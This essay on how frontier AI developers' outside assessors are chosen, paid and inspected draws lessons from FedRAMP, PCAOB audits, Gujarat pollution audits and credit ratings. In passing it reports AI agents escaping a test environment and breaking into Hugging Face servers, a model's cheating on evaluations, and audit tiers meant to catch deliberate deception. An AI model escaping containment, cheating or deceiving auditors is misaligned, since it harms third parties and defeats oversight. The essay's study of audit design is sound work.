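The US government already uses accredited private assessors for cybersecurity, but federal officials make the final decision. FedRAMP, which began in 2011, governs which cloud services federal agencies may use. A cloud company hires an assessor, which must be accredited under ISO/IEC 17020 and meet some extra FedRAMP requirements. The assessor tests the service against a government list of security controls. A federal official reads the report and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can reuse the evidence instead of starting again.

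About 40 assessors do this work. That has been enough to sustain a market, but the programme has been slow, authorising roughly 350 services in its first 13 years. Much of the delay came after the assessor had finished. In 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, said it had cut the typical wait for a final review from more than a year to about five weeks. A frontier model could be superseded during a wait of more than a year.

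The second scheme, Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), covers defence contractors that handle sensitive information. The Defense Department published the first version in January 2020, replaced it with a simpler one in 2021, and began to put the requirement into contracts in November 2025. It scheduled routine use of certificates from outside assessors for November 2026, nearly seven years after the first version. The department already had a standard to work from, because NIST had published the underlying security requirements in 2015. It spent the years after 2020 writing and rewriting its rules while a workforce of assessors slowly formed.

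That workforce is still small. The department estimated in its 2024 rule that about 76,600 companies would need an outside certificate, and there were roughly 80 authorised assessors in late 2025. A certificate lasts three years, so once the scheme is fully running each assessor would have to complete about

76,600 / (80 × 3) ≈ 319 assessments a year,

or more than one every working day. Demand will build up over several years and more firms will probably enter, but a requirement can clearly outrun the supply of people able to carry it out. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to assess. It also has only a few hundred people who do the work, and each assessment is harder because the assessor cannot simply follow a settled list of controls.

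CMMC lets assessors start work before they are accredited. A private body, the Cyber AB, authorises them after government staff have checked the assessors' own security, and they then have 27 months to gain accreditation under ISO/IEC 17020. This let the department build up a supply of assessors while they were still working towards accreditation. For the most sensitive work, the department uses private assessors but has its own staff carry out the final assessment.

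### Weak demand and slow committees

British figures only partly support the usual objection to the standards-first view, which is that a voluntary standard gives nobody a strong reason to buy an assessment. The UK market for AI assurance was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, measured by the value it added to the economy, although Britain had no licensing scheme for assessors and no general duty to hire one. techUK reports that investors, insurers and procurement teams increasingly ask for evidence that an AI system is trustworthy.

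However, that market includes a lot besides independent assessment, and the UK government says market incentives to invest in new assessment methods are weak. Its forecast of £18.8 billion by 2035 would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years and depends on removing barriers to the use of AI.

The demand also comes mostly from customers and investors. Trout and Weil point out that customers are often not the people a frontier model might harm, and the same is true of investors. Without a legal duty, an assessment of the danger to everyone else depends on the developer's goodwill or on pressure from investors and the public. Accreditation alone also does not pay for any work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would fund assessors as well as accredit them.

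The second part of the reply is that standards bodies are slow, and the EU is the clearest example. The European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI.

Supporters of waiting could say that the EU made the mistake of setting legal deadlines before it had the standards. But the delay also shows a drawback of their approach, because if a law cannot take effect until a committee finishes, anyone who can slow the committee can delay the law. The companies that will have to comply often have the most experts to send to the committee. Governments also give up some control. NIST says that once it hands over its draft, it will have no more influence on the final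 standard than a typical contributor to a national standards body.

Assessors' own standards have a related problem, because a small field has few outsiders to write them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that the forum's members have people in common. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, sits on METR's board, was a founding adviser to Transluce and helped found AIUC, the insurer behind the AIUC-1 standard. Overlap like this is normal in a new profession and doesn't prove that any of the standards are bad, but a government should not treat agreement between these organisations as several independent opinions.

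Judging by CMMC, taking the steps strictly in order would be a mistake, because the delays at each step add up. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a gradual approach in which a designating body would begin with what it can check now, such as technical expertise, knowledge of the field and written quality controls. It would approve an assessor only for particular kinds of work, so a firm qualified to assess classroom tutoring software would not automatically be approved to assess cyberweapons. As researchers validated better methods, the body would require assessors to use them to keep their designation.

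SB 813 leaves room for this, because the agency has until 2028 to write its criteria. The case for waiting is much stronger for a licence that vouches for an assessor's conclusions about catastrophic risk, or that protects the developer in court, because nobody can yet say how reliable those conclusions are. The case is weak for rules on access and conflicts of interest, because California can bar an auditor from applying for a job with a client before settling how to measure a model.

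## The case for a public body that inspects or replaces private assessors

A rule against conflicts of interest does little unless someone checks that assessors obey it, and neither complaints nor rare disasters will expose much careless work. Supporters of a public body conclude that someone who can legally demand the assessors' files, and who has no clients to lose, must inspect them.

Some supporters want the public body only to inspect private firms, which would still carry out the assessments. Others want government staff to run the most sensitive tests. The main precedent for inspecting private firms is American accountancy, which first tried to regulate itself.

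### Enron and the end of self-policing

Until 2002, American accounting firms reviewed each other's work. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest, audited Enron, an energy company that hid its debts in partnerships it controlled. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A month later, Andersen announced that Deloitte, a rival, had reviewed its quality controls and found them adequate.

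Andersen's staff had also shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost almost all its business. WorldCom, another Andersen client, revealed an even larger fraud in June 2002. The next month, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises.

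Enron supplied less than 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, though it mattered far more to the Houston partners who handled the account. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless take Enron as a warning about auditors that draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. An assessor of frontier AI would be more exposed to that risk than Andersen was, because it might have only four or five possible clients.

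### What an inspector adds to a licence

A licensing office looks at an assessor's staff, finances and plans, mostly before the work begins. PCAOB inspectors instead pick some of a firm's finished audits, read the working papers and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion it signed. They also examine the firm's quality control system, as Alam explains in *PCAOB inspection deficiencies and audit fees*.

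Inspectors visit audit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year, and firms with fewer at least every three years. The firm sees a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board publishes the final version. The most serious finding is that the auditor signed off on a client's accounts without enough evidence, and it stands even if the accounts turn out to be correct.

An AI inspector could likewise fault an assessor that passed a model after feeble tests, without waiting for the model to hurt anyone. Suppose an assessor skimps on one job in five. If inspectors read ten of its files at random, their chance of picking at least one bad one is

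1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Assessors of frontier AI do so few jobs a year that inspectors could read the file on every one. Recognising bad work would be harder, because AI assessors mostly lack the kind of written standards that accountants have for what counts as enough evidence.

The PCAOB also writes auditing standards, subject to SEC approval, and it can fine firms and bar people from auditing listed companies. It is funded mainly by a levy on listed companies in proportion to their market value. A company can't reduce its payment in response to a bad inspection of its auditor, and the board doesn't need Congress to vote on its funding each year. This only partly answers Ball's worry that politicians would underfund an AI regulator, because the SEC approves the board's budget.

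### What inspections did to audit quality

The most convincing test of inspection comes from a diplomatic dispute. The PCAOB must inspect foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compares the auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The two groups did not observably differ before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. The pattern held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

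More warnings could simply mean more timid auditors. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* offers some evidence against that. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions, including to clients whose accounts contained misstatements and who therefore deserved them. Discipline seems to help too. After the board announced enforcement against one office of a large firm, the firm's other offices did better audits, according to Lamoreaux, Mowchan and Zhang (2023), in *Does Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Regulatory Enforcement Deter Low-Quality Audits?*

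Investors also reacted more strongly to a company's unexpected earnings once the new inspection regime applied to it, as would be expected if they trusted the figures more. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) found this in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* by comparing companies already under the regime with those still waiting, since inspections began to affect companies at different times. But this is only evidence of trust, and a lenient inspector might have reassured investors just as well.

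Better audits may also cost more. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*, which covers audit firms outside the four largest from 2000 to 2011, suggests that clients of the firms inspected every year got better audits but paid significantly higher fees. None of this research can show whether inspections prevent frauds as large as Enron's, because such frauds are too rare for a statistical comparison.

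### Deficiency rates and political pressure

In August 2026 the PCAOB published its latest reports on Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the board's legal office, analysed them on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026).

| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with too little evidence | Ernst & Young alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% | Not given |
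| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 figure would have been between 14% and 17%. Inspectors looked at 64 audits per firm, and Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the latest drop at 1 in 14,000. Either the firms improved remarkably, or the inspectors chose easier files or became more lenient. The board published a staff study to explain the previous year's improvement but nothing similar this time.

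Kramer suspects leniency, though he admits this is speculation. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to shrink its staff. One law firm advised that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings. The board's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work for Ernst & Young, and Kramer asks whether they stayed out of decisions about that firm. He has no proof that anyone intervened, and the law keeps the exchanges between firms and inspectors secret.

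An AI board could face the same suspicion. A levy gives it a steady income but does not stop a hostile government from cutting its budget or replacing its members. If the board published the findings it dropped between draft and final report, with its reasons, outsiders could at least see whether its standards had slipped.

### An inspection board for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because "audited" could otherwise mean anything from three weeks of API access to years inside the company, a problem inspectors would face immediately. A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, favourable or not.

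| Level | Time and access | What it should catch | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; API access and some internal documents | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to model internals, records and staff | Sloppy work and cherry-picked results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
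| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models, decisions and relevant staff | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring system itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, soon, AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. A bank that now reads only that outsiders tested a model would learn from an AAL-1 label that the auditor largely took the company's word.

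The proposed accreditation programme would have tiers. The basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could add endorsements in fields such as biosecurity or alignment. A firm would qualify through its accredited staff and its quality controls. Experts without accreditation could still do limited technical work, such as a virologist helping with one test. The programme would also train academics, who have many of the necessary skills, to enlarge a very small workforce.

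The board would set standards for auditors, and the government would give them final approval. It could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and asking it to repeat the work. It could then fine a careless auditor or withdraw its accreditation. Repeating the work would expose an auditor that skipped tests, but it would be less helpful in resolving a disagreement between two careful auditors, such as one they might have over how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

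The board would be a private non-profit, partly so that it could pay more than government does. To limit capture, Brundage and colleagues want many of its members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and want several governments to share the power to appoint and remove them. Sharing that power would have protected the PCAOB from losing nearly its whole board to one administration. It is also the part of the plan least likely to survive, because American politicians would have to let foreign governments help choose who oversees the auditors of American companies.

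Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body, closer to the industry, that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers police themselves under SEC supervision. Such a body could probably start sooner and hire more easily than a public one. Without a strong public supervisor, though, it would resemble the system that approved of Andersen.

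### Which tests a government should run itself

If a public body only inspects private assessors, the assessors still run the tests. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Public vs Private Bodies* that private assessors should not run some tests. They compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, mostly American, by who designs each audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

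Public bodies did more of this work where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risk was uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, the government plays a large part in all three stages. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence on security, and the government judges only the firms.

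From these cases Stein and colleagues derive three steps for AI:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If the danger is severe or poorly understood, or the information is sensitive, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
3. Choose the kind of assessor that fits both answers.

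A public team may be better suited than a private firm to test whether a model without safeguards could help someone design a pathogen. The danger is great, the test requires deep access to the model, and the results could themselves be useful to a terrorist. Only a few companies build such models, so a public team could handle all the tests. A review of whether a developer followed its own incident procedures is more routine, and a private firm could do it under public supervision.

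This reasoning is persuasive, but the nine cases do not prove it. The study describes who does the work in each industry but does not measure whether the arrangement improves safety. Aviation is also an awkward model, because a public body with the final say can still rely too heavily on the people it oversees. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and Brundage and colleagues blame excessive self-certification and deference to the company.

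### What governments test now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements to test major American developers' models before release. It focuses on cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The UK AI Security Institute studies similar risks, as well as whether models could escape human control and how easily attackers can defeat their safeguards. Stein and colleagues would assign most of these tests to government, which can use classified knowledge of weapons that few private assessors are allowed to see.

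President Trump added a second American scheme on 2 June 2026. His executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to build a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using it to create compulsory licences or approvals for models.

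Industry influenced the scheme before it began. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders including David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

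The White House said on 3 August that the testing framework was final but did not disclose the document, the measures it uses or its start date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Congressional Democrats were still asking for it two months later (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The government has good reason to hide test questions that could teach someone to attack a power grid, but much less reason to hide the rules of the scheme. Without those rules, outsiders know less about these tests than about METR's.

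The administration also wants private assessors. On 3 December the leaders of its AI task force and of the AI companies set a deadline of the end of the month for the companies to hire external safety auditors. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord behind the deadline as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

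### Government examiners inside the companies

Several proposals would make the public role compulsory. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding, government-written standards and mandatory independent audits. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

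The draft SAFE AI Act would go furthest, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act that no longer overrides stronger state laws, would leave the testing to IVOs.

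*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar proposal, based on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Federal examiners would work permanently at each leading developer, with full access to its facilities and models. They could question a decision before the company acted on it, and the company could not replace them with more lenient examiners. Agencies would also publish a scale of hazards, with required safeguards for each level.

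Public inspectors might still grow too close to the staff they see every day. American bank supervisors rotate their lead examiners to reduce that risk. Hiring is a bigger obstacle. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can, though the UK institute has managed to recruit some. Speed is also a problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

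Brundage and colleagues object instead that a government would hold a great deal of power in one place if it audited AI companies, regulated them and used their models for national security. They would have private auditors do most audits and public bodies supervise them. But supervisors need to understand the work, and Stein and colleagues advise public institutes to learn by doing some of the audits themselves. This partly answers Weil's doubt that a government could judge private assessors, because officials who had tested a few frontier models could better tell when an assessor had tested one badly.

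## Does it matter who chooses and pays the assessor?

Even a well-inspected assessor depends on its clients, who can withhold other things besides fees. Under SB 813, the FRONTIER Act and Connecticut's pilot, the developer would normally choose and pay its own assessor. Weil predicts that developers will shop around for a lenient one, and that the fear of losing a licence will be too weak to keep assessors strict. Evidence from pollution audits, bond ratings and factory inspections mostly supports him.

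### When leniency pays

Suppose an assessor discovers that a client has failed. If it reports the failure, the client will go elsewhere. If it passes the client, it keeps the fees but someone may find out. An assessor that cared only about money would pass the client whenever

*V* > *p* × *L*,

where *V* is the future profit from that client, *p* is the chance that someone exposes the false pass, and *L* is what the assessor would then lose.

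If an assessor has five clients, each worth $400,000 a year in profit for the next five years, the profit from one client, *V*, is $2 million. An assessor exposed as lenient would lose its licence and all five clients, so *L* is $10 million. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is only $500,000, so the assessor makes more money by being lenient. That remains true until the chance of exposure reaches 20%.

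With *n* equal clients, *L* is *n* times *V*, so leniency pays whenever *p* is below 1/*n*. An accounting firm with 100 small clients has a reason to be honest once the risk of exposure passes 1%. For an assessor with four or five frontier developers as clients, the threshold is 20% to 25%. Higher fees don't change these thresholds, because they raise *V* and *L* in proportion.

SB 813 bars fees that depend on the result, but that rule doesn't affect next year's contract, which makes up most of *V*. Other remedies change the calculation more.

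| Remedy | What it changes | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | *V* falls to about zero, because the client can neither rehire nor dismiss the assessor | Honesty pays |
| Flat fees from a common pool | The client can't offer more for a pass, but *V* stays if it still chooses the assessor | Leniency still pays |
| Rotation, with one year left | *V* falls to $400,000 | Honesty pays, narrowly |
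| Re-checks of one report in five | *p* rises from 5% to 24% | Honesty pays, narrowly |
| An insurer as the client | *V* turns negative, because the insurer drops an assessor whose false passes cost it money | Honesty pays |

The figure for re-checks assumes that the second assessor recognises every false pass. If it recognises only half, *p* falls to 14.5%, and leniency is profitable again. This matters for AI because two competent testers can disagree about what a result means.

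The model treats leniency as a deliberate calculation. Some psychologists think bias comes before any calculation, because people who are deeply involved in a client's affairs can't judge that client impartially even when they try. An experiment in India found that changing the incentives does make a difference, which suggests that this bias isn't the only cause of leniency.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

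Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The state certified the auditors, made them recertify every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could revoke their certification for false reports.

The audits were still bad. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

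The four economists worked with the state's pollution board on a two-year trial covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants kept the old system. For the other half, the trial changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
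- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. They found that 59% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the auditors had reported 7%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

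The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied. This makes it unlikely that the trial had simply attracted firms that were more honest. It is also evidence against the idea that auditors can't help being biased.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the comparison group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network J-PAL, puts the fall at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits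 barely changed. The dirtiest plants cleaned up most, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated plants got all of them together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. Re-checks alone would be a weak deterrent, because auditors who weren't randomly assigned would still win business by being known as lenient. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee.

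The test also lasted only two years, and auditors and re-checkers might learn to collude over a longer period. The economists estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

Gujarat's officials were slow to act on the results. They approved the changes in 2012 but did not put them into effect until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a charity that helped to fund the research. Software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits whom. Plants pay a fixed price.

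India followed with national rules in August 2025. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* explains that the rules also require auditors to be chosen at random. But a government officer's findings override an auditor's, and nobody has to publish the reports. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system also needs pooled fees, rotation and repeat audits. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing an agency to run the system.

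Pollution is easier to re-check than AI risk. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment and compare the result with a legal limit. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, more than enough to assign auditors by lottery.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the SEC began to recognise certain agencies officially, and financial regulators came to rely on their grades, for example by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds. The company issuing a bond usually chose the agencies that rated it and paid them.

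This ended badly with bonds made from American home loans. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. That figure doesn't prove that Moody's was lenient, because Moody's also assumed in its models that house prices would not fall across the whole country, and many people who weren't paid for ratings made the same mistake.

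Comparing ratings of the same borrower makes it easier to tell leniency from bad luck. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings, while Moody's was already charging issuers. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did while investors were paying. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's switched to charging issuers. Its ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring larger fees or had weaker credit, as the model above would predict.

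Later studies support the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one, which found a wider gap between their ratings when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang's study of a single agency, where the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients, so the agency had people who could do better work.

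Official recognition did little to discipline the agencies. It made their ratings valuable whether or not investors trusted them. In the model's terms, *L* was very large in theory, but the threat to withdraw recognition was hard to believe.

Having investors pay also has problems. A bank that must hold highly rated bonds may want a generous rating as much as the issuer does. Investors can also share a rating without paying for it, which is one explanation for why the agencies began charging issuers. An AI assessor that published its reports for everyone to read would face the same problem.

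Reforms only weakly addressed the link between credit rating agencies and the issuers that pay them. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the agencies to agree to charge up front, so that an issuer would pay for a review even if it disliked the result. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to certain complex bonds. The final law called for a study instead, and the SEC never adopted the plan.

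### Factory audits and the Boeing 737 MAX

Clothing and electronics brands send private auditors to check their suppliers for child labour, locked fire exits and unpaid wages. Either the brand or the factory pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid.

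They also reported fewer when an individual auditor had visited the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience. The result on repeat visits supports rotation, and suggests that changing the person may help even if the firm stays the same. But rotation has a drawback if it replaces an experienced assessor with a novice. Payers were not assigned at random, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways. This makes the study weaker evidence than the Gujarat study, though it covers many more countries.

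Toffel also co-wrote *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), a study of more than 11,000 American garages that test cars' exhaust emissions. It found that garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Competition seems to have made cars more likely to pass, whereas Hadfield and Clark hope that competition in AI assessment will improve the assessors' methods.

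At Boeing, the assessors are the company's own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to appoint the manufacturers' engineers who certify aircraft on its behalf, but under a programme it created in 2005, the manufacturer selects them and they report to its managers. In the model, an employee has one client, so leniency is in the employee's interest unless exposure is certain. This describes the pressure on engineers but is too cynical about them, because many take their duty seriously.

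In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the staff who responded about this work said they had perceived undue pressure. The House Transportation Committee published that figure in 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes, in which software pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made that software much more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known about the change.

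The FAA therefore had a problem with information as well as with incentives, and better-paid or more independent certifiers might not have solved the information problem. Congress responded partly with a December 2020 law that requires the FAA to approve each certifier a manufacturer selects, and penalises managers who interfere with them.

### Access as a form of payment

METR takes no fees from AI companies, so its *V* is zero on a narrow reading of the model. But an assessor that loses access to a leading developer also loses its best evidence, its influence and perhaps its donors, and pooled fees would not change that.

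Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can also substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A developer can do this without changing the assessor's conclusions, by giving access too late to affect a release, leaving an embarrassing system out of scope, or delaying approval of the text until people have lost interest.

An assessor can stay independent under these conditions, since METR criticised Anthropic's risk report and kept its access. But METR has also left out some unflattering claims, and readers can't tell how often assessors do this.

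Non-disclosure terms also lower *p*, since outsiders can't expose a weak assessment if the evidence is secret. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it is sharing more about the confidentiality and publication terms it sets for outside testers. This helps readers judge how free a tester was to criticise, but doesn't give the tester more freedom to do so.

Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't pick whichever assessor asks for the least. They also want waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. The FRONTIER Act would go further by giving IVOs a legal right of access, though a developer could still favour the IVO that used this right least forcefully.

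### The dispute over OpenAI's contact with METR

An assessor inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to explain what they know. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote in a letter on 9 September that new reporting and research suggested OpenAI "may have limited an independent audit of the incident".

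About three weeks later, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry into the incident, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. The three published a joint letter on 8 October.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the fired safety team members say they did nothing wrong in their dealings with METR. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, which it had once given her permission to do for recruiting. She says she had asked for that permission to be removed, but nobody had done it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for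 putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, they also deny leaking to the press concerns about monitoring a new model.

OpenAI says an investigation found a pattern of misconduct by all three researchers, including clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. It did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI has not published the specific reasons.

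The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have good legal reasons to say little about why it dismissed someone. But other OpenAI employees don't know the specific reasons for the firings either, and may now say less when METR asks them a difficult question. The three researchers fear that OpenAI will use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing what auditors can see.

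None of the five remedies in the table above would protect an employee in that position. California's SB 53 protects safety staff at frontier developers when they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but its list doesn't include private assessors. A law that required developers to admit assessors could also protect employees who answered assessors' questions in good faith, and specify in advance which secrets employees must withhold.

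### Which remedies the law has adopted

The AI laws and bills mostly let developers choose their assessor. The EU's AI Act lets a provider pick any suitable notified body, except when police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs an outside check. In that case, a public authority assesses the system.

| Remedy | Where the law uses it now | Main difficulty for frontier AI |
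|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Pollution audits in Gujarat; India's national rules of 2025 | Few assessors, each with different skills |
| Pooled or fixed fees | Fixed audit prices in Gujarat | Assessors depend on access as well as money |
| Rotation | US-listed companies must change their lead audit partner every five years; most EU-listed companies must change firms, usually after ten | A new assessor must learn the developer's systems from the beginning |
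| Re-checks | Massachusetts's audits of contaminated sites; PCAOB inspections of accountants; proposed in the FRONTIER Act | The second assessor needs equal access and skill |
| Insurer as client | No AI law requires it | Little cover exists for frontier developers |

A pure lottery would suit frontier AI badly because it could assign the only firm with strong biologists to a developer whose main danger was cyberattacks, which would serve neither well. A government could instead draw at random from two or three firms qualified to assess the particular danger and keep the chosen firm for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex audits, where learning about a client takes time. With longer terms, assessors would have to learn about a new developer less often, and they still couldn't win a renewal by being lenient.

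Requiring developers to change assessment firms every few years is a weaker safeguard. Gujarat's three-year limit on keeping the same auditor didn't stop false reports, because an auditor known for leniency could expect other plants to hire it. There are also so few firms that assess frontier AI that a developer might run out of new ones. Changing the lead assessor within a firm would be cheaper and would address the problem that Short and colleagues found with repeat visits.

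Weil's plan would make the insurer the assessor's paying client. The insurer wants to hear bad news early, at least about losses it expects to pay for.

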